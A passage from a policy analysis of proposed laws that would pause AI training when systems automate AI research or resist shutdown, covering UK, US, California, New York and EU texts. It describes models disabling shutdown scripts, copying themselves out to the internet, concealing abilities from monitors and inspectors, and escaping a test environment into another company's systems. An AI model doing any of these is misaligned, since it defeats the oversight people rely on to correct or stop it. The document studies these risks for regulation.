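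Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine these forces into one condition. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which make research more productive, which in turn produces better algorithms. They estimate the strength of each of these three links and multiply the estimates. If the product is more than 1, progress can keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. They put the first link at about 6.5 and the last at about 1, so the product exceeds 1 only if a one-point rise on Epoch's capability index makes AI research more than about 15% (1/6.5) more productive. Their rough estimate, based on what engineers report, is 9%. That makes the product about 0.6, so each improvement leads to others, but every round is smaller than the last.

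They stress that the data are poor and that the 9% figure has been rising. Even so, their work undermines the common assumption that full automation guarantees acceleration. The growing difficulty of research could absorb all the extra labour. Fist and colleagues likewise think full automation might only allow the present trend to continue.

Some of the disagreement is about the work AI can't yet do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some participants thought AI would automate one task after another until people had nothing left to do. Others thought the remaining human work would limit progress, as in Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other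 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. A third possibility was that progress would keep creating new kinds of work that only people could do.

Recent measurements don't settle the argument. The sharp acceleration in OpenAI's prediction loss that Cotra and Denain describe may come from AI-driven research, but gw (2026), in the LessWrong comment *gw's Shortform*, attributes it to two years of delayed human research and computing power that OpenAI hadn't yet used. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

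Premise 2 is only that automated research *may* shorten the time to react, which seems right. But "full automation" could be the wrong threshold. In Burtsev's model, self-amplifying progress can begin while people still do part of the research, and before anyone sees progress speed up. It can also arise across several companies that learn from one another, even if none could sustain it alone, so a trigger applied to each company separately would miss it.

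Automated research would be worth watching for even if it never sped up progress, because as people do less of the work, they lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues worry that an AI system with unwanted goals could corrupt the training of its successors. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without oversight, given how uncertain they are about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Loss of oversight is a better-supported reason for the trigger than an intelligence explosion, since it doesn't depend on the value of r.

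### Losing the off switch

Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that a nuclear weapon can't improve itself, replicate itself or resist being shut down, whereas superintelligent AI could do all three. Operators of most machines can deal with an unexpected fault by turning the machine off. Shutdown resistance is unusual among dangerous abilities because it removes that option, whatever the fault.

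The proposed remedy is a pause on training. Even if a model evades its own shutdown, a government can still forbid the next training run, and an electricity company can still cut off a data centre. A model that disables a shutdown script during a test has defeated only one of many ways to stop it.

People lose the remedy altogether only if the system can keep running somewhere they don't control. Clymer and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI agents copy their own software onto the internet, acquire resources and keep improving themselves, perhaps for months or years before they become extremely dangerous. A pause at the company that built them would stop its next model but leave the escaped agents running. The two abilities are more dangerous together in this scenario, because an escaped system that couldn't do AI research couldn't improve itself.

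So premise 3 is true of systems that can survive outside their developer's control. But a law that required proof of that ability would take effect too late and violate premise 1. Lawmakers would have to use a weaker sign, such as a model disabling a stop command in a test, and accept that people could still stop most of the models that did this. No one knows how often such behaviour leads to survival outside the developer's control. Neither Browne nor Chan and colleagues give an estimate, as both write about what future systems could do.

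### Danger without either sign

The clearest counterexample to premise 4 is misuse. A model could help a terrorist make a pathogen while obeying every shutdown command and doing no AI research. Fist and colleagues cite studies in which existing models designed working viral genomes and did significantly better than human virologists on questions about complex laboratory protocols. Chan and colleagues note that defence against a pathogen may be slower than attack, because a virus spreads by itself while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

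Obedient AI can also be dangerous. A government or company with much better AI than its rivals might use it to gain or keep power. That AI would have no reason to resist shutdown by its owners, so tests for resistance would not detect the danger.

Human researchers could also build a dangerous system before AI can automate research. In Burtsev's model, more computing power, money or human effort can drive rapid progress without self-amplification. Toner and colleagues likewise describe a future in which AI improves very quickly while people remain central to the research. The automated research trigger wouldn't go off in that case, leaving only the test for shutdown resistance.

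The two abilities could also appear long before any catastrophe. Toner and colleagues report that some experts expect AI systems that are excellent at AI research to struggle in other fields, because those fields require slow trial and error or data that AI companies don't have. AI research would then be automated some time before the effects reached the rest of the world. This supports premise 4, since a warning is more useful if there is time to act on it. However, companies would complain about a long pause with no visible danger.

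Premise 4 is plausible for one route to disaster, in which AI systems build their successors with little supervision and people lose control of one of them. The premise doesn't cover biological attacks or people seizing power. A law with only these two triggers would need other rules alongside it, much as the Beijing scientists drew separate red lines for weapons and cyberattacks.

Premise 5 is an empirical claim about tests and inspectors, and the workshop gave some reason to doubt it. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress could each explain away data that seemed to favour the other side. They concluded that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

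### How early to draw the line

Even a perfect test is of little use if the response is slow. Suppose it takes six months to detect an ability, confirm the result and order a halt. If the ability doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of:

growth = 2^(t/d)

A common measure of an AI system's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. According to Chan and colleagues, that length used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Automated research might shorten the doubling time further, to something like two months, though that figure is hypothetical.

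Suppose lawmakers want to halt training before AI can complete research projects that take a person six months. To set the trigger, they would divide six months by the growth factor they expect during the delay.

| Doubling time | Growth during a six-month delay | Task length at which the trigger must go off |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3 months |
| 3 months | 4-fold | 6 weeks |
| 2 months | 8-fold | 3 weeks |

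Chan and colleagues report that the best systems already complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. A three-week line is therefore not far above what AI can do now, and companies would surely say a model at that level isn't dangerous. They might be right about that model, but the line has to be this low because other models would follow it during the delay.

Lawmakers have to lower the threshold further to allow for testing errors, halving it again if a test might show only half of a model's true ability. A faster response allows a higher threshold. With a two-month doubling time, cutting the delay from six months to two would raise the threshold from three-week projects to three-month ones. Giving an agency the power to order a temporary halt before it has confirmed a result may therefore help more than improving the test.

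Assuming a steady doubling time may also be too optimistic. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software quality is shorter than the last. The first four would take about a year. The next five would take less than five months, so software quality would grow 32-fold before a six-month process had finished. Software quality isn't the same as task length, and their figures for r may be too high. But if the figures are roughly right, a threshold that gave enough warning in the first year would give almost none in the second.

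The same arithmetic shows why a trigger can't replace preparation. Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices take more than two years to implement. If companies started that work only when the trigger went off and kept training, the ability would grow in two years about 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time and 256-fold with a three-month one. Companies therefore have to either prepare the safeguards well before the trigger or pause until the safeguards are ready.

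### What nuclear law can teach

Hernández uses nuclear agreements as her model for a ban on dangerous AI. She points out that they cover precursors that inspectors can measure, rather than outlawing "weapons that might end humanity". Her examples include 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. She wants AI law to have equally definite thresholds, and suggests autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception as illustrations.

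The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the figures for plutonium and uranium to plan inspections. It calls them "significant quantities", meaning roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. A country can lawfully hold far more if it declares the material and lets inspectors check it. The agency also sets targets for how quickly inspectors should notice that material is missing, based on how long it would take to turn that material into a weapon. The lead-time problem arises here too, and the IAEA's approach to it is probably a better lesson for AI law than the number of kilograms.

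The comparison also fails because a capability is harder to measure than a stockpile. Two competent laboratories should agree on the mass of a piece of plutonium, but two competent teams can get very different scores from the same AI model if one gives it better tools or more time. The model might also behave differently when it is being inspected.

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly, if at all. If that amount shrank at the rate Scher and colleagues cite for computing, 8 kilograms would become 0.9 after two years. Plutonium is also hard to produce, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes or hours.

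Chips are the closest thing in AI to fissile material because they are physical, scarce and countable, so the analogy supports compute thresholds better than capability triggers. Only the general idea of regulating a step before the weapon applies to capabilities, and lawmakers would still need a way to measure that step.

### One trigger or both

Automated AI R&D is mainly a sign that officials may soon have less time to make decisions, and shutdown resistance is a sign that those decisions may not work. A company could fully automate research using models that always stop when told to, so it could move dangerously fast but would still be able to stop. Another company might have a model that evades shutdown but is very poor at AI research, which would be a control problem that wasn't yet growing by itself.

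A law could pause training when either capability appeared, or only when both did. Suppose the test for each capability catches 80% of the real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, and that the errors are independent. Requiring only one capability would catch 96% of the dangers, with false alarms in 19% of harmless cases. Requiring both would reduce false alarms to 1% of harmless cases but catch only 64% of the dangers. These numbers are invented, and real errors wouldn't be independent, since a model that hid one ability might well hide the other, but they illustrate the tradeoff between missed dangers and false alarms. Requiring both would also mean waiting until a system that might escape could already improve itself, which is the combination that most needs preventing.

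Either capability should therefore be enough to trigger legal action, but the consequences can differ. Clymer and colleagues' two thresholds, one for automation and one for rapid improvement, follow the same principle. For automated research, Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, pausing particular research workloads in data centres or limiting how much capabilities can rise in a given period. Fist and colleagues would encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to deploying existing AI more widely. These measures would do little about a model that evades shutdown. An agency would have to stop that model and any training based on it until the developer could show that its stop commands worked.

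## How bills and laws word these triggers

As of December 2026, neither Britain nor the United States has a law that halts AI training because a system can automate AI research or evade shutdown. Legislators in both countries proposed such laws that year, but the drafts often differ from what their sponsors told the press. One US bill, which its sponsors presented as a remedy for dangerous systems, would let officials act only after an incident. Another would pause training at once, but who had to stop would depend on computing power.

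### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote it and published it the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The clauses described here come from ControlAI's draft, and some may have changed before the bill reached Parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the central definition from the version Sobel introduced, and the quoted passage differs from the draft only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities".

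Under that definition, a system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage UK security by overpowering or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This defines superintelligence by its outcome, so it has the weakness Hernández identified. Much of the bill therefore deals with precursors, which ControlAI divides into resources, skills and accelerants.

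A precursor resource is a measurable input that is essential to building superintelligence. The home secretary would have to list computing power as one and could add others. The main suppliers would keep a register of how much computing power each customer gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of using its chips for an offence under the bill would have to report it, but the draft doesn't limit how much computing power anyone can use.

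The draft names four precursor skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it with little or no human direction. To avoid "material" improvements in these skills, developers would have to take precautions set by the home secretary, such as filtering the training data and not rewarding the behaviour during reinforcement learning. An improvement is material if an expert would consider it meaningful. Regulations could name a test score as evidence of a material improvement, but not as conclusive evidence, so a company couldn't protect itself by training a model to score just below the threshold.

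A company that ignored the precautions would face a fine, but Clause 7 treats any activity designed to produce a material improvement in one of the four skills as facilitating superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. It is no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or was secondary to other research. Read literally, the clause would expose a security firm to prosecution if it trained a model to break into networks to find vulnerabilities before criminals did.

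Automated AI R&D is the only accelerant the draft names. Clause 14 bans it outright, with no threshold or licensing option, and clause 7 also covers it. A company convicted under either clause could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If it carried on, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, that comes to £2 billion plus up to about £2.7 million a day.

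### What "material autonomy" decides

Clause 6 describes automated AI R&D very broadly, including choosing hypotheses, designing experiments, training and testing models, generating training data, setting up reward mechanisms and designing AI chips. AI companies already use AI for much of this. The clause doesn't outlaw ordinary AI engineering because it applies only when AI systems do the research "to a substantial extent", which the draft leaves undefined, and act with "material autonomy".

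A system acts with material autonomy if it sets or materially influences the aims or methods of the research without a person approving them before each material stage. Influence is easy to show, because an assistant has probably influenced the methods if a researcher adopts its suggestion. Whether a system meets the definition therefore depends almost entirely on whether a person gave that approval.

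A company can legally run ten experiments proposed by an AI agent if a researcher approves the list first. But if the agent then studies the results overnight and starts an eleventh experiment of its own design, the company may have committed a crime, depending on whether a court considers the eleventh a new material stage.

The draft also doesn't set a minimum standard for the approval. In the clause on skills, human involvement doesn't count if it is "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on material autonomy lacks those words. Judges often assume that a difference in wording within one statute is deliberate, so a company could argue that a researcher who clicks "approve" without reading has still approved. Adding the phrase to the material autonomy clause would largely fix this.

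An accelerant is an "objective", in this case enabling AI systems to do the research, so the offence doesn't depend on how good the AI is, as a capability trigger would. A team could break the law by working towards automation with systems that were still very bad at it, which is about as early as a trigger can apply. Prosecutors would have to prove what the team was trying to do, presumably from its plans and messages.

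The draft also has obvious cross-reference errors. The subsection that defines material autonomy refers to itself instead of the one before it, and the clause on penalties cites "section 14(1)", although clause 14 has no subsections. Courts can usually correct such errors, but a defendant facing life in prison would raise them.

### Where shutdown fits in the British bill

Sobel told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be capable of "resisting attempts to shut it down", Pinsent Masons reports, but avoiding shutdown isn't one of the four skills. The definition of superintelligence does depend on defeating human authorities, but only state authorities count. Disabling its own developer's stop command would therefore not be enough for a model to meet the definition.

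ControlAI may have thought that shutdown avoidance didn't need to be listed as a separate skill because a system would use hacking, manipulation and money to avoid shutdown. That is reasonable for a system trying to survive outside its developer's data centre, but it doesn't cover a model that edits a shutdown script it already has permission to edit. The home secretary could add shutdown avoidance as a fifth skill through regulations, which Parliament would have to approve.

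Sobel has also proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes it as a last-resort power for a minister to order data centres to shut down during an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties support the amendment. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to "escape human oversight", which is closer to shutdown resistance than anything in the main bill. The remedy also suits the problem better, because cutting off a data centre doesn't depend on the model complying with a shutdown command.

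### How a British minister could stop the work

A criminal trial takes far too long to prevent anything, so the draft gives the home secretary two faster powers.

A suspension notice orders a company to stop a particular activity, or to stop using particular systems or chips. To issue one, the home secretary must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or is likely to, and that carrying on would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice states how long it lasts, and the draft sets no maximum. A home secretary who learned that a company was letting AI agents run its research would use this power.

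An emergency direction can require the same things of a company that has obeyed every rule, if one of the precursor skills in its system "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to national security. A direction lasts up to six months. The home secretary can renew it for up to six months, but must review the evidence and give Parliament written reasons each time. Disobeying either order carries up to two years in prison.

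The emergency direction is a true capability trigger for a pause, and the word "approaching" gives it some of the lead time needed given the doubling times. But it applies only to skills. Automated AI research is an accelerant and shutdown avoidance isn't on any list, so neither could justify an emergency direction by itself. For automated research, the minister could use a suspension notice instead. The minister could use neither power against a company whose model evaded shutdown without breaking any rule, unless the model was also dangerously good at something like hacking.

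Inspectors would have unusually strong powers to find out what a system can do. They could run their own tests on a company's model, forbid staff to watch, and forbid the company to keep a record of the questions. This would make it much harder for a developer to train a model specifically to pass the tests.

The bill covers only activities carried out in the United Kingdom, including projects where a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens there. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would probably have to comply even if it trained its models on chips abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic could continue their work in the United States.

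The UK government won't back the bill but is "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo. In a December 2025 written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on gathering evidence. Private members' bills seldom become law without government support, but Sobel hopes at least to make ministers confront the issue before Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He has joined a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

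### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's text bans any system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, was broader. It covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The bill might therefore allow a model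 that the summary would have banned, such as one that matches people at many tasks but outperforms them at only a few.

The pause, by contrast, would begin as soon as the bill became law and would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. European law uses the same threshold to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the limit in MIRI's draft agreement is a tenth as high. DeepSeek-R1 would fall below the bill's threshold. The pause would apply without anyone testing a model for any ability, so it has all the weaknesses of a compute threshold.

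The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Both conditions depend on the government, so a developer couldn't end the pause by proving that its models were safe. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by publishing minimal rules. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

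Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted another part of the bill, a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. But Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A developer would need to know whether the capacity for self-modification makes a system illegal or is only a warning sign.

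"Modify its own functions" is the closest phrase to automated AI research, but it's a poor match. It arguably covers an agent that writes itself a new software tool, which most people wouldn't call research. It also doesn't cover a system that designs and trains its successor, because that system doesn't change its own functions.

The sponsors' documents also differed on how to treat systems that resist shutdown. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on 3 September, included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban. Under the summary published with it, the new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which implies that a company could keep the model once it had fixed the problem. The summary's approach seems more workable, because developers can sometimes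 train a behaviour out of a model, and an outright ban would give them little reason to report it.

Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a good objection wherever the bill names an ability without setting a level. A chatbot that can write a convincing villain can deceive people to some degree, so a ban on systems able to deceive would cover nearly every model on the market unless the text set a level or let the department set one. The objection doesn't affect the pause, which depends on a number.

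Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which commonly means being forced to dissolve. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that he preferred "a more measured approach".

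### The Human Control Over AI Act

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed the US bill that comes closest to using both precursors as triggers. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. This account comes from *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026), which relied on a summary Khanna gave the broadcaster CNBC. At the end of September, Khanna was still planning to introduce the bill.

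In the summary's wording, both are behaviour triggers. The ban covers a model that improves itself or changes its shutdown controls, but not one that merely could. It is also limited to models that do this "on their own", so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover a model that rewrites its own training code or builds a more capable successor when told to. The summary doesn't resolve either case, and both are much more likely than a model that starts improving itself unasked.

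Khanna would also regulate what people do. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled a kill switch, a containment system or the logs would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. An activity trigger like this is easier to prove than a model's intentions because courts routinely decide questions such as who switched off the logging.

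The agency would license training as well as deployment, so it could refuse permission before a training run began. Khanna consulted METR, MIRI and Palisade Research, a nonprofit that has tested whether models resist shutdown.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Under the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security may order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" has already occurred. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) makes this sound like a capability trigger, describing the bill as letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a system "that can cause catastrophic harm".

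Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

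Only the second item requires harm, so officials could act on a warning sign. This is the most precise definition of shutdown resistance in any of the bills, and it makes the behaviour alone a sufficient trigger. It may be slightly wider than the sponsors meant, because the first item doesn't specify who interferes, so an employee who blocked a shutdown order could trigger it.

All four exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion is sensible up to a point, since a company that risked a shutdown order every time its testers found a problem would soon stop looking. But even if a model sabotaged every shutdown command in a laboratory test, the secretary would have no power to act until the model did so elsewhere.

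The exclusion might cover the kind of event that Lieu has used to argue for the bill. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this happened during structured testing. The government could reply that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, and the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires a controlled environment, would support that reply. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face made the breach public, so the bill's drafters probably did not have that case in mind.

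The bill would apply to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, this excludes models used only inside the company, where automated research would happen first. It may also exclude new models, because a model released this year earned nothing last year, though the drafters probably meant earnings from the company's whole AI business. Homeland Security could close both gaps when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year.

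An order takes effect at once. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider but must comply in the meantime. The request fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The fine for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day, so a company at the $500 million revenue floor could owe its entire annual AI revenue after 25 days. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day.

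The actions named in the bill are stopping a model from running, cutting off users and shutting the system down. An order must be "proportionate" to the incident and "may include" those actions, which perhaps leaves room to stop a training run, but the text never mentions doing so. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights, whereas the British bill would usually have a court destroy them after a conviction. Preserving the weights lets investigators work out what went wrong, but it also leaves the company with a model that it could train further.

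### Reporting incidents and limiting growth

The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act words the trigger for automated research differently, covering models shown to automate AI research "when unprompted". If "unprompted" means that nobody asked, the condition misses the usual case, since companies that want AI to do their research will tell it to. It would instead cover a model that starts doing research on its own initiative during another job, which would be alarming but is a different problem. The vagueness would do limited harm in a reporting law, but much more if Congress copied the phrase into a law that stopped training.

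The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closer to a pause. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Officials could slow capability growth without having to decide when a model had become able to automate research. But they would need an agreed measure of capability, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still arguing about how to measure it.

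Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every three months, as Chan and colleagues report, it would grow 64-fold in that period. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow about six-fold.

None of these US proposals had become law by early December. In August, Lieu wanted Congress to pass the kill switch bill by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Cappelletti thought the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026).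 But a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

### Laws already passed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model evading its developer's or user's control, if that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing such risks. The plan must cover internal use of models, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight.

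The California law also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, including loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. That exception is narrower than the one in the kill switch bill. A model that cheated its way out of an ordinary coding test would still count, because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The statute has no trigger for automated AI research and does not require developers to stop training.

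New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's model but has a shorter reporting deadline. Like California's law, it requires plans and reports but doesn't impose a pause. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers both precursors. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models among the possible sources. Companies that follow the code are also supposed to consider whether a model can evade human oversight or automate AI research.

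The code also contains something close to a pause, though no capability on its list halts training by itself. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using risk tiers they define in advance, usually by capability. If a risk isn't acceptable, they have to add safeguards or take other measures before continuing. So a company could set a tier at "can automate AI research" and bind itself to stop there until its safeguards were ready. But the company chooses the tier and decides whether the model has reached it. The European Commission can challenge the result, and under the AI Act it can restrict a model's sale or have the company withdraw it.

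These statutes and the code could still help a future pause, because they already require companies to look for loss of control and to describe how they manage internal use. A regulator would need that information to apply any of the triggers in the 2026 bills.

The table sorts the texts by kind of trigger. It omits the immediate pause in the Sanders and Casar bill because that pause depends on computing power.

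| Text | Kind of trigger | What sets it off | Who decides | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill, ban on accelerants | Activity | Working towards AI R&D by systems with "material autonomy" | Courts, or the home secretary for a suspension notice | Up to life in prison; suspension of the work | Not law; no government support |
| UK bill, emergency direction | Capability | One of four skills nears a dangerous level | Home secretary | A halt of up to six months, renewable | Same bill |
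| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, precursor characteristics | Capability | Ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons | New federal department | A ban in Casar's account, closer watching in Stan's | Not law |
| Human Control Over AI Act, ban on models | Behaviour | A model improves itself or changes its shutdown controls | New federal agency | A ban until the agency approves | Not law; still in planning in late September |
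| Human Control Over AI Act, offences | Activity | Staff disable kill switches, containment or logs | Courts | Criminal penalties | Same bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Behaviour | Interference with shutdown, concealment or loss of control, outside testing | Secretary of homeland security | An order to restrict or shut down the system | Not law |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Behaviour | A model automates AI research "when unprompted" | Not settled by the phrase | A report | Not law |
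| SAFE AI Act draft | Capability | Capabilities grow too fast | Federal government | Limits on growth | Discussion draft |
| California SB 53 | Behaviour | Harmful loss of control, or deception that subverts controls | Developer reports, state enforces | A report within 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Behaviour | A safety incident | Developer reports, state enforces | A report within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
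| EU code of practice | Capability | A model reaches a risk tier that the company set | Company, under Commission supervision | Safeguards before development continues | In operation; voluntary |

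## What counts as automating AI research

Every leading AI company already uses AI to help build its next models, so a law against automated AI research has to define how much AI involvement counts as automation. Fist and colleagues call any use of AI to speed up AI research "automated", and "fully automated" only when AI systems run the whole process. Nearly all the disagreement is about what level of automation between those two should trigger the law.

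### The parts of the work

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing and debugging its code and collecting or generating its data.

Coding is the most automated part of AI research. According to Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers still set the goal but often leave the method to Claude.

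AI can also run clearly specified experiments well. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at this. Large training runs are harder, because they spread across many machines and engineers have to watch for signs of failure and intervene. Chan, Padarath and colleagues found little data on how well AI does that job. AI systems already help with analysis, for example by drawing charts and finding patterns across many runs.

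The main dispute is about choosing which experiments to run, a skill researchers call research taste. In April 2026, Anthropic published a safety project in which Claude agents designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals. It thinks AI may acquire taste in time, as it has acquired other abilities, but it can't rule out that this will require a new kind of model. It also argues that taste matters less than people suppose, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

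Project management is partly automated. Agents hand hours of work to other agents, but senior staff still decide what a team should build next.

Definitions differ on whether to include chip design. The ControlAI draft lists it as AI research, but the four activities above don't include it, and Clymer and colleagues count only software work. Chip production may limit AI progress, so automating chip design could eventually matter a great deal. But a new chip takes years to go from design to data centre, so a law meant to catch sudden acceleration could reasonably exclude it.

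### Counting the work AI does

The most obvious way to define automated AI research is by the share of the work that AI does. A company can count the lines of code AI writes or the tasks it completes, and an inspector can check the count.

AI may do a large share of the work but add a small share of the value. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce low-value code. A reader of the blog added that measuring AI's share of the work misses how AI changes what work a company does. For instance, Anthropic's staff use Claude for clean-up jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. If a team's people keep doing their usual 100 tasks and AI does 900 additional minor ones, AI does 90% of the tasks without replacing anyone.

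Clymer and colleagues suggest a cleverer definition, under which AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering if giving up the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. This measures how much the agents contribute to productivity rather than how much of the work they do. If AI multiplies each person's output by the same factor, a laboratory meets this definition when that factor exceeds two.

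That is a lower bar than "most" suggests. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate of the multiplier was about four. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but it may well have been above two. No company will lay off half its researchers to test this, so a regulator using this definition would have to rely on estimates like these.

### Measuring the speed-up

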